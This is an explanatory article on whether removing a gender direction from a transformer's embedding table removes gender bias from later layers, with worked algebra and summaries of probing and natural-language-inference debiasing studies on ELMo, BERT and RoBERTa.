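# Does removing gender bias from a transformer's embedding layer remove it from the later layers?

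## How a transformer represents words, and how gender is removed from word vectors

Gender bias in a language model is a stereotyped association between gender and something else. For example, the model treats "nurse" as female in a text that never gives the nurse's gender. Early work on removing such associations dealt with word embeddings, which are tables that assign each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer also begins with a table of word vectors, but it then changes each vector many times, depending on the other words in the text. Removing gender from the table takes a few lines of algebra, but it is harder to determine whether this also removes gender bias from the later layers and from the model's behavior.

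### One sentence through a transformer

BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), first splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while rare ones are split into parts. For example, "lossless" becomes "loss" and "less" (*Pretraining without Wordpieces*, 2022). In the sentence "The nurse said that she was late", all seven words are common enough to stay whole.

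The embedding layer is a lookup table with one row per word piece. In the smaller of BERT's two original versions, each row holds 768 numbers. BERT takes the row for "nurse", adds one vector for the word's position in the text and another for which of two input passages it belongs to, and passes the sum to the first layer. The row is a static embedding, which means it is the same whether the text calls the nurse "she" or "he", or uses "nurse" as a verb, as in "to nurse a grudge".

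Twelve layers follow, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between words. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel (twelve in this version of BERT), and each head has its own learned matrices. At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by three of its matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update "she", the head takes the dot product of the query at "she" with the key at each of the seven positions, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. It divides each dot product by √64 = 8 to get an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

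If the score for "nurse" is 2 and the other six scores are 0, "nurse" gets a weight of about 0.55 and each of the others about 0.07. The head multiplies each of the seven values by its weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the vector at "she".

BERT's attention runs in both directions, so a head can carry information from "she" back to "nurse" as well as from "nurse" to "she". In GPT-style models, a word can attend only to itself and the words before it. The vector at "she" can therefore still pick up whatever the model associates with nurses, but the vector at "nurse" cannot pick up anything from the "she" three words later.

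The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix (giving 3,072 numbers in BERT), applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the original vector.

Both kinds of block add to the vector, and neither replaces it. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, a twelve-layer model ends with

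h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a₁₂ + f₁₂)

where h₀ is the embedding output and aₖ and fₖ are what the attention block and the feed-forward block of layer k have added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The vector for "nurse" after any of these layers is a contextual representation, because it depends on the whole sentence, or in a GPT-style model on the part up to that word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless another layer actively deletes it. That holds for gender as for anything else.

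At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score per word piece, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A GPT-style model predicts the next piece, so after "The nurse said that" it gives one probability to "she" and another to "he". To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Both kinds of training adjust the embedding table and all the blocks together, so if nurses in the training text are mostly women, any part of the network may come to reflect that.

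### Finding a gender direction and projecting it out

A gender direction is a direction in vector space that separates male from female words. The simplest estimate is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", divided by its own length so that the result, v, has length one. For any word vector x, the dot product x·v then measures how far x points along v, and projection removes exactly that part:

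x′ = x − (x·v)v

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that vectors have only two entries, "he" is (7, 1) and "she" is (1, −7). Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (6, 8), and dividing that by its length, 10, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is x = (2, −4), then x·v = 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, and the negative sign puts "nurse" on the female side. Subtracting −2 times v from x gives (2 + 1.2, −4 + 1.6) = (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with v is zero.

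| Word | x | x·v | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| she | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) |
| nurse | (2, −4) | −2 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| surgeon | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) |

"Nurse" and "surgeon" no longer differ along v, but they still differ in other directions. "He" and "she", however, have become the same vector. This always happens when v is computed from "he" minus "she", because projecting v out of both words removes the whole difference between them. Anyone who debiases an embedding table therefore has to decide which words to leave unchanged.

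Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, developed the standard method for removing gender from word vectors. They used word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News. A single word pair gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so they took ten pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and daughter/son, and computed the principal components of the differences between the paired vectors. They used the top component, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the gender direction. It explained the majority of the variance.

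They then separated words that are gendered by definition, like "queen", from words that aren't, like "nurse". They picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, and a classifier trained on that list extended it to 6,449 words out of 3 million. They treated every other word as neutral and removed its component along the gender direction. For pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", they kept a gender difference but made the two words equal in everything else, so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

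Bolukbasi and colleagues used the table to generate 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y", before and after debiasing, and asked crowd-workers to judge them. The share that a majority of raters called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. For example, the original table completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, later showed that much of the bias could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

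In 2016, the table of word vectors was the whole representation. A program looked up "nurse" in the table and got the same vector for every sentence. In a transformer, removing gender from the table directly changes only h₀, the first term of a long sum. This changes the input to every later block but leaves the pretrained matrices inside those blocks unchanged, so editing the table alone can't determine what the blocks will add to the sum. In the smaller BERT, the table of word pieces accounts for about 23 million of 110 million parameters, so nearly four fifths of the network is untouched.

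### Gender information and gender bias

A vector carries gender information if we can use it to predict the gender of a person in the text. A good model often needs this information. In "The nurse said that she was late", the word "she" refers to someone female, and a correct representation of the sentence includes this. But "The nurse said that the train was late" doesn't give the nurse's gender. If the vector for "nurse" still marks the nurse as female, it reflects a stereotype, which is gender bias.

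Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which is only associated with the word. Their test prompts include "The woman is nice, isn't …", where "she" follows from the meaning of "woman", and "The nurse is nice, isn't …", where "she" is only a stereotype. They compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B, a GPT-style model from Meta, gave to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word. On average, the expected gender received 91% of the probability for factual prompts and 68% for stereotypical ones.

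Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, use a regression to separate the effect of a word's factual gender from that of its stereotype, with both scored from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The regression predicts the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because". For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the coefficients were 0.311 for factual gender and 0.234 for the stereotype, so a stereotype affected the pronoun about three quarters as much as factual gender did. Ideal debiasing would reduce the stereotype coefficient to zero and leave the factual gender coefficient unchanged, since "The king laughed because" should still lead to "he".

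BERT's attention can carry "female" from "she" to "nurse", and the vector for "nurse" will then contain more gender information in later layers than it did in the embedding table. This increase may only mean that BERT has read the sentence correctly. To count it as bias, an experiment needs sentences that leave the gender open, or another way to remove the gender information that the sentence states.

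### Probes and bias scores

Researchers usually look for gender information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. They run many sentences through the model, store the vectors from one layer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Accuracy well above chance means that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and a good probe shows only a correlation. A flexible probe may also memorise its training words, so some studies compare its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on randomly assigned ones. Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because a probe that can only draw a straight boundary will miss gender information that such a boundary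 can't separate.

Bias scores are either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic measure uses the model's internal vectors or word probabilities. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between each neutral word and the gender direction, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the original table. The he/she regression above is also intrinsic, though word probabilities are a borderline case and Veloso and Schütze class theirs as extrinsic. An extrinsic measure uses decisions on a task, such as which occupation a classifier assigns to a biography, whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another, or which person it links a pronoun to. On WinoBias, a pronoun test, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was 33.6 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it.

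The choice of bias measure matters for embedding debiasing because a score computed along the gender direction falls to zero by construction once a projection removes that direction from the vectors. Testing whether bias remains requires a different measure or a later layer.

### Two claims about later layers

When people say that gender bias "re-emerges" in a transformer, they can mean two different things. They can mean that an unmodified model shows little bias at the embedding output and more in the later layers, which can be tested by measuring the model layer by layer. They can also mean that bias returns in the later layers after someone removes gender from the embedding layer. Testing this requires changing the embedding and then measuring the later layers.

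If a word's gender component grows through the layers of an untouched model, whether it returns after debiasing depends on how those layers increase it. Suppose the vector for "nurse" starts with a gender component of 0.1, and a later layer multiplies that component by ten. It rises to 1 in the untouched model, but if it is projected out at the start, it stays at zero. Now suppose the later layer instead adds 1 to the gender component of any vector related to nursing, whatever that component was before. In the untouched model the component rises to 1.1, which looks almost the same as in the first case, but after projection it still rises to 1.

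The absence of a rise also doesn't show that a projection will remove bias from the later layers. If a model's embedding table is strongly gendered and its later layers are equally so, there is no rise, but its blocks might still rebuild the bias after the projection.

A convincing test of whether gender information returns in later layers must therefore compare the debiased model with the original at the same layer, using the same measure. It must also check how much gender information remained at the embedding output. If the projection missed some, a probe at layer eight may be detecting that remainder rather than anything the later layers restored.

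## How later layers can bring gender back

To see what projecting out the gender direction v does to the end of the network, take the residual sum from the previous section and compute the dot product of every term with v:

h₁₂·v = h₀·v + (a₁·v + f₁·v) + … + (a₁₂·v + f₁₂·v)

Projection makes h₀·v zero. The other 24 terms may change, because the blocks now compute their outputs from edited vectors, but their sum need not be zero.

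For example, suppose vectors have only two entries. The first is gender, with negative numbers for female, and the second is how strongly a word relates to nursing. After projection, "nurse" is (0, 1). A unit in a feed-forward block has one set of weights for reading the vector and another for writing to it. Suppose one unit reads with (0, 1) and writes with (−0.8, 0). It computes 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which the nonlinear function leaves unchanged because it is positive. The unit then adds 1 × (−0.8, 0) to the stream, so "nurse" becomes (−0.8, 1).

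If "nurse" was originally (−0.3, 1), the projection only changes its later gender component from −1.1 to −0.8, because this unit adds −0.8 either way.

The sum above leaves out layer normalisation. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) derives the exact version for BERT, with one term each for the input, the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the biases (constants that the model adds to every vector). Normalisation multiplies each entry of the vector by its own learned number, which can change the vector's direction. The projected "nurse" from the previous section, (3.2, −2.4), has a dot product of zero with v = (0.6, 0.8). If normalisation doubles the first entry, the dot product becomes 1.92. The same step also changes the direction of the difference between "he" and "she", so v may be the wrong direction to measure a few layers later, and the 1.92 is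 not a sign that a stereotype has come back.

Mickus and colleagues also measured each term's share of the whole vector, with the four shares summing to one. The input has the largest share at first, but only 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward blocks contribute 0.4 or more in most layers. The input can still have a large influence when its share is small, because it also affects what every block adds.

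### Associations stored in the weights

The unit in the example stores an association between nursing and "female" in its weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such associations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 sentences like "The nurse is crying because" and measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Adding random noise to the embeddings of all the words reduced this difference by 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. To see which blocks brought the bias back, they kept the noise but restored the outputs of selected blocks to their noise-free values.

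The largest effects came from early feed-forward blocks at the occupation word and late attention blocks at the last word of the sentence. When Cai and colleagues held the feed-forward blocks at their noisy outputs, restoring the early layers no longer had an effect. They concluded that early feed-forward blocks add gender to the occupation's vector and late attention blocks carry it to the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

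Similar experiments on other models gave partly consistent results. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes swapping feed-forward outputs between occupations with opposite stereotypes, such as "entrepreneur" and "librarian". In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the lower layers were mainly responsible for the bias. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) covers LLaMA models in which bias was most prominent in the feed-forward blocks of roughly the first 15% of layers, but also in those between 65% and 93% of the way through.

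These findings all come from models with their original embeddings. The noise in Cai and colleagues' experiment destroys a word's identity along with its gender, so the experiment can't show whether a block responds to the word "nurse" itself or amplifies a gender component already in the word's embedding. Projecting gender out of the embeddings would stop the amplification but not the response to the word.

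### Gendered words elsewhere in the sentence

Even if the embedding row for "nurse" contains no gender information, attention can add some from words like "she" and "mother", which debiasing methods usually leave gendered on purpose. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) gives this as a reason why methods designed for static embeddings may fail in models like BERT.

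Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, measured this kind of transfer in ELMo, an earlier model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. They trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word alone, in sentences like "the engineer went back to her home". They added a gender-swapped copy of each of their about 600 sentences, so the occupation itself didn't indicate gender. The classifier was right for 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones, so the occupation vectors must have contained information about gender from the surrounding words.

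Most of this is gender information that the sentence states, not bias, but the gap between 95.1% and 80.6% is harder to justify. Attention can also carry a stereotype from one word to another. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* that a stereotypically male or female occupation in the context influences how a model represents the gender of a first name.

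Stored stereotypes and stated pronouns can be active in a model at the same time. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026) used texts that refer to a technician as "they", mention a customer who is "she", and then need a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" follows the stereotype. For each of these three explanations, they looked for a part of the residual stream that, when swapped between two texts, changes the pronoun as the explanation predicts. They found one for each explanation in each of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer, swapping the stereotype part produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

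The parts of the model used for the stereotype overlapped with those used for the correct pronoun. Removing the stereotype from a later layer could therefore also damage the model's ability to use the pronoun it was given.

### Traces left in the debiased vectors

Projection removes gender along v, but it hardly changes which neutral words are close to each other. For two word vectors x and y, the dot product after projection is

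x′·y′ = x·y − (x·v)(y·v)

Removing the gender component from two word vectors changes their similarity by only 0.0064 if both have length one and a gender component of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the word2vec table. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender such traces reveal. They tested two debiased tables: the projected word2vec table from 2016 and GN-GloVe, whose training method concentrates gender in the last entry of each vector so that users can drop that entry. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest as male or female by their component along "he" minus "she" in the original table.

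| Test | word2vec, original → debiased | GloVe, original → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters: agreement with the gender labels | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Train a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words: accuracy on the other 4,000 | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its share of male-labelled neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
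| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two tests. Both debiased tables also still associated female names with family and the arts, and male names with careers, mathematics and science. All six of these results were statistically significant, though the weakest only barely (p = 0.0467).

The clusters may reflect topics as well as stereotypes. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so clothing and sport could explain part of the result. This concern applies less to the professions. Their correlation in the projected table fell more than the correlation for all words, but it remained substantial.

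A feed-forward block could use these traces as Gonen and Goldberg's classifier did, and write the result along v. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, and feed-forward blocks also compute nonlinear functions. Mickus and colleagues found that linear approximations of BERT's blocks left 30% to 60% of the variance in the outputs unexplained. But Gonen and Goldberg studied only static embeddings and trained their classifier on the debiased vectors. A pretrained transformer's blocks learned from the original vectors, so they can use the traces only if they already responded to them before the edit.

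### Gender directions that differ by layer

Later layers may also represent gender along a different direction than the embedding table does. Suppose the table uses v = (1, 0) and a later layer uses w = (0.6, 0.8). An embedding that equals (0, 1) after projection has no component along v, but its component along w is 0.8.

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) estimated a separate gender direction for each layer of the smaller BERT. They wrote two versions of a text that differed only in eleven pairs of gendered words, such as "queen" and "king", and ran both through the model. At each layer they subtracted the vectors of one version from those of the other and took the top principal component of the differences.

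In the unmodified model, the gender direction at the embedding output, v, was very similar to the gender directions in the later layers. Bhardwaj and colleagues took this to mean that BERT mostly passes on the gender information it gets from the embedding. They then projected v out of the embedding output, fed the result to layer 1, estimated a new direction there, projected that out too, and continued to layer 12. The new directions were much less similar to v. So v is a reasonable guide to gender in the later layers of the unmodified model, but a poor one after debiasing. A researcher who projects v out of the embedding and then looks for gender along v at layer 8 may find almost none, even though gender is present in another direction.

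This doesn't show how much gender information was left, because principal component analysis gives a top direction even if the differences are tiny. The two texts also contained openly gendered words, so the directions may reflect those words rather than stereotypes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested BERT with all thirteen directions removed. They trained small networks on its vectors to rate the intensity of emotions in tweets, then used the networks to rate sentences that differ only in a person's gender, such as "my mother" versus "my father". For anger, using last-layer vectors, the original model rated the male version higher in 366 of 385 comparisons and the female version higher in 18. After the removal, the counts were 212 and 161. The average gap fell from 0.0316 to 0.0149 where the male version scored higher, but rose from 0.0074 to 0.0121 where the female version did. The correlation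 between predicted and correct ratings for tweets stayed at about 0.63.

Classifiers that predicted the gender of single words also did much worse on the debiased vectors. In the deeper layers, they fell below a baseline that didn't use BERT. Removing a separate direction at every layer therefore reduced both gender information and bias on these tests. But Bhardwaj and colleagues compared only the original model with the one debiased at every layer, so their results don't show what debiasing the embedding layer alone would have achieved.

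### What later layers can and cannot add

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what later layers can do. It states that no computation on data can increase the information that the data contains about something else. Let G be the gender of a person in the text, S the text, H₀ all the vectors at the embedding output and Hₖ all the vectors at layer k. Write I(G; S) for the mutual information, which is how much knowing S reduces the uncertainty about G. Then

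I(G; S) ≥ I(G; H₀) ≥ I(G; Hₖ)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to BERT and shows that if no two texts produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the text does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in GPT-style models, different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two texts with the same vector.

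If every word still has a different vector after projection, the vectors still determine the text. In this sense, the projection has made information about gender harder to extract but hasn't removed any of it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that their result fails when two words have the same vector. Projecting the difference between "he" and "she" out of both vectors makes them identical. "The nurse said that she was late" and the same sentence with "he" then become identical inputs, so every later layer produces the same output for both.

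The inequality applies to the whole sequence of vectors, so the vector at a single position can still gain information. For example, attention can copy "female" from the vector for "she" into the vector for "nurse".

Later layers can also make information easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) compares this to decryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a set of allowed predictors, and computation can increase this quantity.

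For example, suppose female words have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and male words have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. A feed-forward block can compute the absolute value of the sum of the two entries, which is 2 for the female words and 0 for the male ones, and write it to a third entry. A linear probe at the next layer can then classify every word correctly, although the block has added no information. Researchers can look for this effect in real models by erasing a property at one layer and probing for it at the next.

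A model can stereotype people without any information about their actual gender. For example, if a set of sentences is about nurses, half of them women and half men, and never reveals which are which, no probe at any layer can predict a nurse's gender better than chance. But a feed-forward block can still add −0.8 along v to every "nurse", and the model will then prefer "she" every time. A probe for actual gender would miss this bias.

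### When the same table predicts the output

Many models have tied embeddings, which means the embedding table is also the output matrix that turns the final vector into word scores. BERT and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, while the newer Qwen3 family ties them only in models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as having tied embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as having untied ones.

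In a tied model, which uses the same embedding table for input and output, editing the table changes both unless the researcher first makes a separate copy for one of them. A word's output score is roughly the dot product of its row with the final vector. If a projection removes the gender direction v from the row for "nurse", the final vector's component along v no longer affects the output score of "nurse". This removes one way that "she" earlier in the sentence could make "nurse" more likely.

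The pronouns work differently, because debiasing methods usually leave their rows gendered. Suppose "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (−1, 0), and the final vector is (−0.8, 1), as in the first example. The scores are −0.8 for "he" and 0.8 for "she". If these are the only two options, softmax gives "she" a probability of 83%. With the projected vector (0, 1), each pronoun would get 50%. So anything the later layers add along v still affects the choice of pronoun.

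Projecting v out of the pronouns as well can give "he" and "she" the same row. If it does, a tied model always gives them the same probability, even after "The king laughed because", so a bias test that compares the two pronouns will give a perfect score whatever the later layers contain. In an untied model, the same edit to the input table leaves the output rows different, so the model can still prefer one pronoun.

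Tying also affects what the gender direction represents. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a GPT-style model. After the best linear mapping, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input table. They traced this to early training, when the output side dominates updates to the shared table. A gender direction from a tied table may therefore reflect how the model chooses between "he" and "she" more than how its early layers use gender. In the untied version, the average cosine similarity between a word's input and output vectors was 0.012 without any mapping, so the gender direction in the input table may have little to do with the one in the output matrix that decides the pronoun.

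## Removing gender from the input vectors of ELMo and BERT

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether editing the embedding layer alone can reduce bias. They projected gender out of the input vectors of ELMo and BERT, did not edit the later layers, which could have reintroduced it, and counted the models' gendered inferences. The count fell for both models, but for BERT only when the projection was already in place during training on the task. This is the strongest evidence that editing the embedding layer can be enough to reduce bias.

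### The inference test

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "The accountant ate a bagel" and the hypothesis is "The woman ate a bagel", the right answer is neutral, because the premise doesn't give the accountant's gender. A model that treats accountants as male may answer "contradiction" here, and "entailment" when the hypothesis is "The man ate a bagel".

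Dev and colleagues generated more than two million such pairs from one template, in which a subject does something to an object. They combined 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words: man/woman, guy/girl and gentleman/lady. They left out gendered occupations, such as "nun" and "salesman". The two sentences in a pair differ only in their subject, and the right answer is always neutral.

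If nᵢ is the probability that a model gives to "neutral" for pair i, and there are M pairs, the scores are:

- Net Neutral: NN = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M) / M, the average probability of "neutral".
- Fraction Neutral: FN, the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer.
- Threshold: T:0.5 and T:0.7, the shares of pairs for which nᵢ is above 0.5 or 0.7.

A perfect model would score 1 on all of them. For the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", one model gave the hypothesis "The man owns a cabinet" a probability of 0.497 for entailment, 0.238 for neutral and 0.264 for contradiction. For "The woman owns a cabinet", the probabilities were 0.040, 0.306 and 0.654, in the same order. On these two pairs alone, NN would be (0.238 + 0.306) / 2 = 0.272, and the other scores would be zero.

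That model used GloVe, a table of static embeddings. Dev and colleagues used SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs from Stanford, to train inference models built on GloVe, ELMo and BERT. All three got 87% to 90% of SNLI's own test pairs right, but only about 39% of the occupation pairs.

Projecting "he" minus "she" out of the GloVe table raised NN from 0.387 to 0.480. As a control, Dev and colleagues projected out random directions, which gave an average NN of 0.362. So the improvement came from removing gender in particular, at least for static embeddings.

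### ELMo: projecting before or after the later layers

ELMo produces three vectors for each word. The first depends only on the word's spelling, so it is a static embedding. Two layers of recurrent networks then use the rest of the sentence to compute the other two. These layers could have learned stereotypes of their own, since Zhao and colleagues found that male people appear nearly three times as often as female people in ELMo's training text. The inference model takes a weighted sum of all three vectors as input.

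In their first experiment, Dev and colleagues projected a gender direction out of each of ELMo's three layers after ELMo had computed all three. To find the directions, they averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences, because a word's vector in layers 2 and 3 changes with the sentence. In a second experiment, they projected "he" minus "she" out of layer 1 only, before ELMo computed layers 2 and 3.

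| ELMo | NN | FN | T:0.5 | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.063 |
| Gender, all layers, after computation | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.363 | 0.079 |
| Random direction, all layers | 0.428 | 0.412 | 0.372 | 0.115 |
| Gender, layer 1 only, before layers 2 and 3 | 0.488 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.364 |
| Random direction, layer 1 only | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.309 | 0.062 |

Removing the gender direction from all three layers of ELMo barely reduced gender bias, and removing random directions worked about as well. Removing the gender direction from layer 1 alone worked much better. This lowered accuracy on the SNLI test only from 88.37% to 88.04%, while removing it from all three layers lowered accuracy to 87.42%.

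The order of computation can explain why removing gender from one layer works better than removing it from three. Suppose the first entry of a vector is gender, "nurse" is (−0.3, 0, 0) and "mechanic" is (0.3, 0, 0), leaving out everything else about the two words. Suppose also that layer 2 doubles the gender entry and adds the result to the second entry for medical words and to the third entry for technical ones. "Nurse" becomes (−0.3, −0.6, 0) and "mechanic" becomes (0.3, 0, 0.6). These vectors point in different directions, so no single projection can remove gender from both. Removing the first entry, for example, leaves −0.6 in one vector and 0.6 in the other. But if the projection comes before layer 2, the gender entry is zero for both words and the layer adds nothing.

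This works only if the later layers amplify the gender component instead of responding to the word's other features. The rise in NN from 0.417 to 0.488 therefore suggests that part of ELMo's bias depended on the gender component of the input vectors. But Dev and colleagues didn't measure the vectors in layers 2 and 3, and they found the gender direction differently in their two experiments, so order may not be the whole explanation.

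### BERT: projecting before or after fine-tuning

To use BERT for inference, Dev and colleagues added a small classifier and fine-tuned the model, meaning they continued training the pretrained network on the new task. They projected "he" minus "she" out of the table of word pieces in two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned BERT normally and applied the projection only at test time. In the other, they applied it during both fine-tuning and testing, so the layers above never received the removed component.

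| BERT | NN | FN | T:0.5 | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.209 |
| Gender, test only | 0.396 | 0.371 | 0.341 | 0.167 |
| Random direction, test only | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.328 | 0.201 |
| Gender, fine-tuning and test | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.354 |
| Random direction, fine-tuning and test | 0.338 | 0.296 | 0.253 | 0.168 |

Applying the projection only at test time made BERT slightly less neutral, and removing a random direction had almost the same effect on NN. So removing gender from the embedding table did not make BERT's decisions less biased when the later layers had been trained with the original table.

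Applying the projection during fine-tuning as well raised NN to 0.516, the highest of the three models. BERT's accuracy on the SNLI test set was almost unchanged, at 90.22% before and 90.23% after.

The random controls make the size of this improvement uncertain. With a random projection during fine-tuning and testing, NN averaged 0.338 over eight directions, well below the original 0.421, although Dev and colleagues call the effect of the random projections negligible. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, and removing it should hardly matter. The drop is probably due to the neutrality scores varying a lot between fine-tuning runs, even though accuracy on the SNLI test usually varied by no more than 0.3 points. The gender projection improved NN by 0.095 compared with the original model and by 0.178 compared with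 the random controls, so it probably did reduce the bias.

In a doctoral dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment, Attenuated Bias*, Dev (2020) later found a similar improvement in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but a different pretraining procedure. Keeping the projection in place during fine-tuning raised NN from 0.364, the original model's score, to 0.481. Dev also tried iterative nullspace projection, which removes many directions one after another, but applied it only once, before fine-tuning. NN was then almost unchanged, at 0.366. Dev suspected that fine-tuning had undone most of the edit, and concluded that debiasing has to be maintained throughout training.

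But in *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) found that a single edit can also work. They projected gender out of RoBERTa's table once and then let fine-tuning change the table freely. NN rose from 0.349 to 0.489, though FN rose less than in the dissertation, from 0.321 to 0.418. Rotating the table to make the gender and occupation directions perpendicular, a gentler edit than deleting gender, raised NN to 0.566. Starting fine-tuning from a debiased table may therefore be enough. They also tried freezing the table during fine-tuning, but the scores varied too much in preliminary tests.

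### What retraining the later layers changes

The projection helped BERT only when it was in place during fine-tuning, which has at least two possible explanations. Pretraining may have given the later layers gender associations, which fine-tuning with a debiased input then weakened. Or BERT may learn much of the measured bias during fine-tuning, and the projection makes that bias harder to learn.

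The second explanation is plausible because the people who wrote SNLI's sentences introduced their own stereotypes. The scores also depend heavily on the training data. Dev and colleagues report an NN of 0.338 for RoBERTa trained on SNLI, but only 0.014 for RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs. Both models began with the same pretrained network, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

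Researchers could separate the two explanations by freezing BERT's pretrained layers and training only the classifier on top. Dev and colleagues came close to this with ELMo. They retrained only the inference model that reads ELMo's layers, not the layers themselves, and the projection on layer 1 still reduced the bias. So a debiased input can help even if the pretrained layers above it are unchanged. But they trained the inference model on the new vectors, and they didn't test ELMo with the projection applied only at test time.

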